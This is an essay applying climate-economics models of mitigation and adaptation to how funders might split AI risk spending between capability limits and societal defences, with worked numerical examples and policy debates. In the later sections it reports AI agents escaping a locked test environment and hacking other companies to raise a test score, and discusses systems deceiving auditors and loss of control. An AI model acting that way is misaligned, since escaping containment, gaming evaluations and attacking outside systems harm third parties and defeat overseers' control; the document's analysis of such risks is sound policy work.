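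The poor country in the example emits as much as the rich one, so the example fits a large developing economy such as India better than Chad or Malawi. The smallest emitters have few cuts to offer in return for aid. Donors that want to buy emissions cuts would therefore send their money to large emitters, which are often not the countries that most need protection.

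## How would such a model split AI risk spending?

A funder of AI risk work can add up costs in the same way as the planner in a climate model. Capability limits correspond to mitigation because they act on the source of the harm, and societal defences correspond to adaptation.

| Climate models | AI risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Capability limits | A developer withholds a model that can carry out cyberattacks |
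| Adaptation | Societal defences | A hospital updates its software and installs backup systems |
| Gross damages | Harm if nobody defended | Losses from attacks on unprepared hospitals |
| Protection level, P | Share of that harm that defences avoid | Updates and backups avoid 60% of the losses |
| Residual damages | Harm left after defence | The other 40% |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws the same comparison. It defines adaptation to AI as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. It cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, and says that work on the most advanced AI concentrates on limits. The best share for adaptation can change greatly over time, as it does in AD-WITCH, so the 27% is not a target for AI funders.

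Limiting an AI model's capabilities also takes away some of its benefits. If a developer removes knowledge of virology from the model, it becomes less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues see this as a reason to invest in defences, which let people keep the benefits.

### What counts as a defence

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Capability limits act on the first two steps. Societal defences, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy, act on the last three.

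For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files (remedy). The next table gives more examples from Bernardi and colleagues.

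| Risk | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminal penalties | Tools that detect AI-made content | Investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Better detection of intruders | AI that finds and repairs software flaws | Backup power and repair plans |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Rules against automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval and audits | Removing harmful AI systems from their roles |

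Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how well any of these measures works, so a modeller would have to get an estimate of P elsewhere. Several weak measures can combine to give a high P. Suppose avoidance stops 20% of attacks, defence blocks 30% of the rest, and remedy removes 25% of the harm from those that succeed. The remaining harm is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 42%, so P is 0.58. This assumes that the measures fail independently, but an attacker skilled enough to get past one may also get past the others.

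### When do limits deserve more of the money?

By the 1 − P rule, defences that would avoid 60% of a harm also cut the value of limits on it by 60%. The small model used earlier to test whether mitigation and adaptation are substitutes can also show how this rule would divide a budget. The model's numbers are invented, and it again starts with $100 billion of gross harm.

| Case | Harm that limits prevent | Share of the rest that defences avoid | Spending on limits ($bn) | Spending on defences ($bn) | Harm left ($bn) |
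|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost the same | 25% | 25% | 9.4 | 9.4 | 56.3 |
| Defences a third cheaper | 20% | 40% | 6.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 |
| Defences can avoid at most 10% | 30% | 10% | 13.5 | 1.5 | 63.0 |

Limits take half the budget in the first case, 27% in the second and 90% in the third. A low ceiling on defences also shrinks the total budget, from $18.8 billion to $15 billion, because the extra spending on limits doesn't fully replace the lost spending on defences.

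Nobody has measured these ceilings for AI, so funders have to judge which harms have a low one. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that societies have long experience of adapting when new technology gives criminals better tools. She is much less confident that they could adapt to AI systems that try to take control. Bernardi and colleagues list defences against a gradual loss of control, such as audits and human approval, which might work while people can still reverse an AI system's decisions. But a system that can deceive its auditors would leave P close to zero. On these views, a funder would spend more on limits to prevent a takeover and on defences against fraud.

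### Building defences before a capability spreads

Many defences against AI are stocks, like sea walls. A hospital's backup systems, for example, take time to build, protect it for years and gradually become outdated. The next model, which also uses invented numbers, includes the delay in building defences.

Suppose work on defences begins when a company first builds a model with a dangerous capability. Only that company can use the model until others catch up. The stock of defences, S, starts at zero, gains 0.25 a year and loses value at a rate of 10% a year. After t years it is:

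S = 2.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))

Defences avoid S/(1 + S) of the harm, the same form as in AD-MERGE 2.0. The last column shows what happens if people build twice as fast.

| Time before the capability spreads | Harm avoided | Harm avoided, building twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 20% |
| 1 year | 19% | 32% |
| 2 years | 31% | 48% |
| 5 years | 50% | 66% |

Suppose the capability's spread sets off a single wave of attacks that would cost $100 billion without defences. When people are building defences, the attacks cost $81 billion if the capability spreads after one year and $69 billion if it spreads after two, so the extra year of delay saves $12 billion. If nobody were building defences, the attacks would cost $100 billion in either case, and the only gain from delay would be suffering the loss a year later. Delay is worth more when people are building defences, so delay and defence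 are complements.

Delaying the spread of a capability also makes it more valuable to build defences faster, at first. Doubling the pace avoids another 13% of the harm if the capability spreads after one year, and another 16% if it spreads after two. Beyond about three years, further delay reduces the gain from doubling the pace, because defences built at the normal pace would already avoid much of the harm.

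The complementarity between delay and defences depends on the harm arriving all at once. Suppose instead that the capability does $100 billion of harm every year once it has spread. Delaying the spread from the end of the first year to the end of the second then saves $100 billion without defences, but only about $74 billion with them, because the defences would have prevented the rest of the harm. Delay and defences are substitutes in this case, as mitigation and adaptation usually are in the climate models. A funder worried about one devastating attack therefore has more reason to pay for both together than a funder worried about routine fraud.

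### Adaptation buffers

Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between the first warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She was replying to people who wanted to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely.

Her argument rests on the difference between the most advanced AI and AI with a fixed level of capability. A government can watch the most advanced AI by following the few companies able to afford the largest computing clusters. But a terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

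Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough soil to extract traces of uranium from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can control.

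In the climate models' terms, limiting a fixed capability costs more each year and has less effect. Toner therefore favours delaying the spread, for example by keeping the newest models private, and using the time to build defences. For cyberattacks, she suggests training infrastructure operators, putting the best AI into defensive software and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly.

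People can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier. Suppose an electricity company needs two years to replace its control systems, and attackers will have a new capability six months after the first AI company develops it. To finish in time, the electricity company has to start eighteen months before the capability exists. In the defence-stock model, starting that early raises the share of harm avoided from 11% to 31%, with no further limits on AI.

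Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She does not claim that buffers will always be long enough, and she doubts that society would cope if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived together.

### How long is the buffer?

Researchers estimate the buffer by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and users can often remove the safeguards.

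The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this gap "preparation time". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

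The table below compares these results with estimates from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to earlier closed models, and the CAISI lags in the table are the differences between GLM-5.2's release date and theirs.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
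| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | about 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | Overall capability | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall capability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

In AISI's own hacking tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6–10 months, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure, which is for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows no further narrowing, though the two organisations use different tests. A sharp improvement in closed models in April 2026 may be one reason. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match that jump.

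The true gap may be longer than some of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true gap would be seven or eight months. AISI's figures could instead overstate the gap, because its testers did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

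At the pace assumed in the defence-stock model, people who start building defences only when the first closed model appears would avoid 8% of the harm with a four-month lag and 12% with a seven-month lag. These percentages depend on invented inputs. But if important defences take years to build, a lag of a few months leaves little time for them, which makes forecasting more valuable.

Developers can give defenders a little more time by restricting access to a new model. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). This is a capability limit, but it also helps people build defences, since the partners can look for weaknesses before attackers do.

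A defence also has to reach users before it protects them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix before users receive it therefore gives attackers time to exploit the flaw, so part of a defence budget should pay for faster delivery.

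### How much risk is AI worth?

The split also depends on how much people gain from AI and how much they would pay for safety. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied these questions in two models. In one, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he considers how long to use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

He values a year of life in the United States at about six times what a person consumes in a year. If each year of AI use brings a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so people should continue. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. In general, the stopping point is where:

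value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. These are Jones's results for an annual risk of 1%:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
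| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption from the start, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the answer is. He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives, because a longer life stays valuable even when people are rich.

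The only choice in this model is when to stop using the AI, which is a capability limit, but a simple extension can add defences. Suppose defences halve the annual risk from 2% to 1%. With a risk aversion of 2, people should then use the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk of extinction, whereas without defences they would take no risk. On these assumptions, the defences make people better off but increase the total risk. Adaptation delays emissions cuts in AD-MERGE 2.0 for a similar reason. If the defences did not work, people would have taken a risk they would otherwise have refused.

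### How large should the budget be?

In his second model, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI regardless and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. Extinction is a one-time risk at the end of a period of about ten years. With spending x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. In the standard case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is 0.5. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

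Jones values a life at $10 million, a figure that US agencies use for safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the standard case, which counts only people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving some weight to future generations raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

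| Change from the standard case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| Extinction risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was small or spending was ineffective. The average therefore combines very different assumptions about whether money can reduce the risk. Jones had little evidence on this, so he allowed φ to be anything from 0 to 1.

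This model has a single budget, in which a dollar for vaccines counts the same as a dollar for enforcing a limit. Neither of Jones's models therefore shows how to split spending between defences and limits. But if a funder can spend only on defences, φ works like a ceiling on P. Lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts optimal spending by more than half. In his first model, the larger remaining risk makes stopping earlier more attractive. Together, the two models favour limits when defences have a low ceiling, as the 1 − P rule does.

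### Does delay help or hurt?

Other economists have studied the speed of AI development. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) showed, according to Jones, that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be optimal if its costs are irreversible.

As a simplified example, suppose a technology would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for ten years but has a 20% chance of doing $200 billion of permanent harm. Adopting it at once is worth $60 billion on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth $72 billion, because people give up a year of benefits but never suffer the harm. If they could instead withdraw a dangerous technology after a year and undo all the harm, adopting it at once would be worth $82 billion, which is better than waiting.

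Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) offers an argument for speeding up economic growth. As Jones describes their work, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could then be the best policy, because it would end this period sooner.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year until people are rich enough to protect themselves. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9%. If faster growth halves the time, the total risk falls to 2.5%. But if faster growth also doubles the annual risk, the total goes back up to 4.9%.

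This argument resembles Schelling's view that growth is a poor country's best defence against climate change. It conflicts with the case for adaptation buffers only if defences depend more on wealth and new technology than on time. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computers gains from a two-year delay. A vaccine that scientists can develop only with more advanced AI would arrive later if a government slowed all AI development. It would not be delayed if the government only stopped dangerous models from spreading and let the scientists keep using them.

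## Where does the climate model fit AI risk badly?

AI risk differs from climate change in ways that affect the best split between capability limits and societal defences. Some differences favour limits, some favour defences, and nobody yet knows which the others favour.

### No common measure of the threat

Climate economists disagree about how much harm 3 °C of warming would do, but they agree on how to measure warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on temperature whether it comes from a car or a power station. AI risk has no equivalent measure. An AI model that writes convincing scams and one that helps design a virus may be equally advanced, but no index adds the two threats together. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) attributes AI risk to interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure.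 If so, the same AI model could do little harm in one country and a lot in another.

Estimates of the damage are mostly informed guesses. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he does not show how he reached this figure. Even a reliable figure would not be enough for the model, because the value of limits depends on how fast damage rises with capability.

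Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, question whether one of the largest supposed AI risks exists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use the term "speculative risk" for catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its users' intentions. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which.

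Limits on AI waste money if the risk is zero, but may deserve most of the budget if it is large. Without a damage curve, we therefore don't know which way to move the split, but we have more reason to fund research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI would do $2 trillion of harm, and limits costing $100 billion would prevent it. The limits are worth buying, because they would prevent an expected $200 billion of harm. But if $10 billion of research would first show whether the danger is real, we would buy the limits only if they were needed, and the expected cost would fall to $20 billion, provided the answer came in time.

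### Defences that go out of date

Emissions cuts take decades to affect the climate, while some adaptation helps at once. With AI, limits often take effect faster than adaptation. A developer can withhold a model today, but a hospital may need years to replace its computers. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can use a new capability without the slow organisational changes that most businesses need. These differences in speed favour limits over adaptation in the short run.

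Over a longer period, new capabilities also make old defences obsolete. The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that investment in cyber defence now has to grow as fast as attackers' capabilities.

In the previous section's model of defence stocks, defences lose 10% of their value each year, and steady investment eventually avoids 71% of the harm. If they lost 50% a year, the same investment would eventually avoid only 33%, and reaching 71% would cost five times as much. An extra year to build defences before a $100 billion wave of attacks would save about $8 billion instead of $12 billion, because those defences would not last as long.

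Slowing AI progress could make defences last longer. If it cut the share of defences lost each year from 50% to 25%, the same investment would eventually avoid 50% of the harm instead of 33%. Slowing AI and investing in defences would then be complements, much as slower warming lets farmers replace machinery when it wears out. These rates are invented, so the direction of the long-run effect remains uncertain.

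### When AI also supplies the defence

An AI model that can break into a hospital's network can also find the flaws the hospital needs to fix, whereas carbon dioxide does not help a town build a sea wall. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which added language models to its fuzzers, programs that test software with large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

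This history is encouraging only if people can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. An article in Lawfare predicts that defenders will struggle with tens of thousands of newly discovered flaws, and describes as speculative a future in which AI defences prevail. It cites the SQL Slammer worm, which scanned over 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes.

The effect on the split depends on who a limit applies to. Suppose defenders have one year before attackers gain a capability, and access to the new AI lets defenders work twice as fast. In the earlier table, this raises the share of harm they avoid from 19% to 32%. A limit that also locked out defenders would remove that gain. This difference therefore favours defences over blanket limits, but also favours selective access, like the early access that Z.ai gave its security partners.

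Unauthorised people can gain access to a model even when its developer limits it to selected users. Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, through a contractor, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

### What a limit gives up

Many emissions cuts replace dirty energy with clean energy, so people keep their heating and transport. A limit on AI capabilities may leave people with no substitute for what the AI would have provided. Amodei wants slower progress, yet he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. This potential loss shifts the optimal mix towards defences and towards limits narrow enough to preserve most of the benefits.

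Limits on AI that block only harmful uses are difficult to design. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a criminal who uses AI to research a company's employees and write each of them a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and nothing in it shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A limit strict enough to stop the fraud would also stop the marketing. Email filters and browser warnings can block the fraud without restricting the AI.

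Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is a partial counterpart to clean energy. It could reduce the harm from a capability without giving it up. Alignment research is neither a capability limit nor a societal defence, so a funder who splits the whole budget between those two would leave it out.

### A few developers instead of every emitter

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so limits on AI should be easier to agree on. In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But endorsing a slower pace is easier than slowing down, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic and its competitors went on announcing more powerful models.

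A slowdown in one country might also slow its rivals, the opposite of carbon leakage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6–7 months behind American AI, and would be 13–14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are predictions, since nobody has tried these policies.

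The small number of developers strengthens the case for limits on the most advanced AI, but not for limits on capabilities that have already spread. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo a policy that relies on controlling a few companies. Such a policy could also give those companies more power, which is a risk in itself.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

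Limiting warming reduces floods, droughts and heat deaths together. A single mitigation measure would reduce AI harms less evenly, so the best split between mitigation and adaptation probably differs from one harm to another.

| Harm | How defences work | Effect on the value of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Filters, software updates and screening can block attacks, whichever AI the attacker uses | Lower where these work well |
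| Accidents | The organisation using a faulty system often suffers first and can withdraw it | Lower if the cause is clear and the harm stays local |
| Loss of control | Security measures help, but a capable system may find ways around them | Higher if it can defeat several defences at once |

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI accidents with nuclear accidents. A country that builds unsafe reactors endangers mainly its own people, so it has reason to be careful. They accept that this incentive is weaker when the cause of harm is unclear, as with social media.

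They also argue that defences against misuse will protect people from misaligned AI, and that an unreliable system would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The OpenAI incident partly supports them, because the agents misbehaved during a test, the economic damage was minimal, and OpenAI paused training. But the agents had already broken into other companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. If more capable systems can do this repeatedly, the protection level will be low and limits will be worth more, as in the climate models where adaptation cannot stop a catastrophe.

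### Who pays for AI defences?

Economists often call adaptation a local private good. That label fits some AI defences and not others.

| Defence | Who benefits | Who has reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a company's own software | The company, and anyone its hijacked computers might attack | The company, up to its own benefit |
| Fixing a shared software component | Everyone who uses it | Hardly any single user |
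| Disease surveillance | Everyone an outbreak might reach | Governments, though each benefits from the others' spending |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Everyone a biological attack might reach | Few suppliers, unless all of them must screen |

Even the benefits of updating software are only partly private. Suppose an update costs a company $10,000 and prevents expected losses of $8,000 to the company and $5,000 to others. The update is worthwhile overall, but the company will not install it because it would lose $2,000. DNA screening has a different problem, which it shares with a sea wall that has a low section. An attacker can order from a supplier that does not screen.

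An article from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, adds that energy, water and healthcare organisations have strong short-term incentives to stay connected to the internet. The benefits of resilience are hard to measure before an attack, so these organisations put off building it. Unless governments pay for the missing defences, limits on AI will be worth more.

### How well do AI defences work?

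To calculate the split between mitigation and adaptation, a planner needs to know what share of harm defences prevent at each level of spending. But the cybersecurity evidence from 2026 consists mostly of counts of flaws and successful attacks.

In spring 2026, AISI measured the threat from Mythos by testing it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a specially built system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. On defence, the newsletter reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. A week later, it reported that the security company VulnCheck had checked Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos in defence, and found only one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that came directly from the programme.

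Both figures suggest that repair was much slower than discovery, but they are early figures. Developers need time to write and test a fix, and the catalogue may not list the programme as the source of every flaw it found. Neither figure measures how many attacks the eventual repairs prevented.

Later in the year, Anthropic found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, Punto Informatico reports. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. A leading AI company can afford such a search more easily than a school or small hospital can. The count does not measure how serious the problems were, what it cost to fix them or how much harm the fixes will prevent.

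A better study would give AI-assisted security testing to a randomly chosen half of a large group of similar hospitals and compare their losses and spending with those of the other half. Serious attacks on any one hospital are rare, so the study would need many hospitals or several years.

For biosecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders, using AI to assess new compounds, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Their reasoning is plausible because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, but they don't estimate how much harm these measures would avoid or what they would cost. Sending disguised orders to DNA suppliers would show how often screening fails, but estimating the protection level would also require knowing what attackers do after a supplier refuses them.

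### The case for resilience first

Better defences work wherever a threat comes from. A hospital with secure computers and good backups is safer from an American model, a Chinese model or a criminal who uses no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on AI work for at most a few months before others catch up. To make the limits last, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even the movement of researchers.

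They also cite a case where limits threatened a useful defence. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way into encrypted messages, because it feared criminals would use the technology. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping.

The weak point of resilience is that it depends on governments to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government has a poor record at this. They also expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. By the 1 − P rule, defences that have been planned but not put in place do not reduce the value of limits.

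### The case for pacing

Pacing matters most if AI could do irreversible harm before defences are ready. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, but do not ask for an immediate pause.

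Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are strong enough, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He would place independent evaluators inside AI companies to check that they keep their commitments. This partly addresses the worry that companies would cheat, but it does not bind developers in countries that refuse to take part.

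In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. The limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of a law, though President Trump could veto it.

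Critics disagree about whether this goes too far or not far enough. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, signed the July statement but thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. His objection is a reason to have a public body set the pace, whatever the right pace is.

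### The case for both together

Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said developers may need to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Toner's adaptation buffers rest on the same reasoning, which is strongest when the harm would come in one wave and governments use the delay to build defences.

Supporters of resilience accept some of this. Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. A funder could pay for such testing, early access for defenders and DNA screening without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

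Other measures conflict, because reducing one danger can increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that open AI models spread power and strengthen resilience, but they acknowledge that releasing them could also let out an AI system that nobody can control. They therefore doubt that compromise will work in general. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful open model has to judge whether that danger is greater than the danger of concentrated power and weaker resilience.
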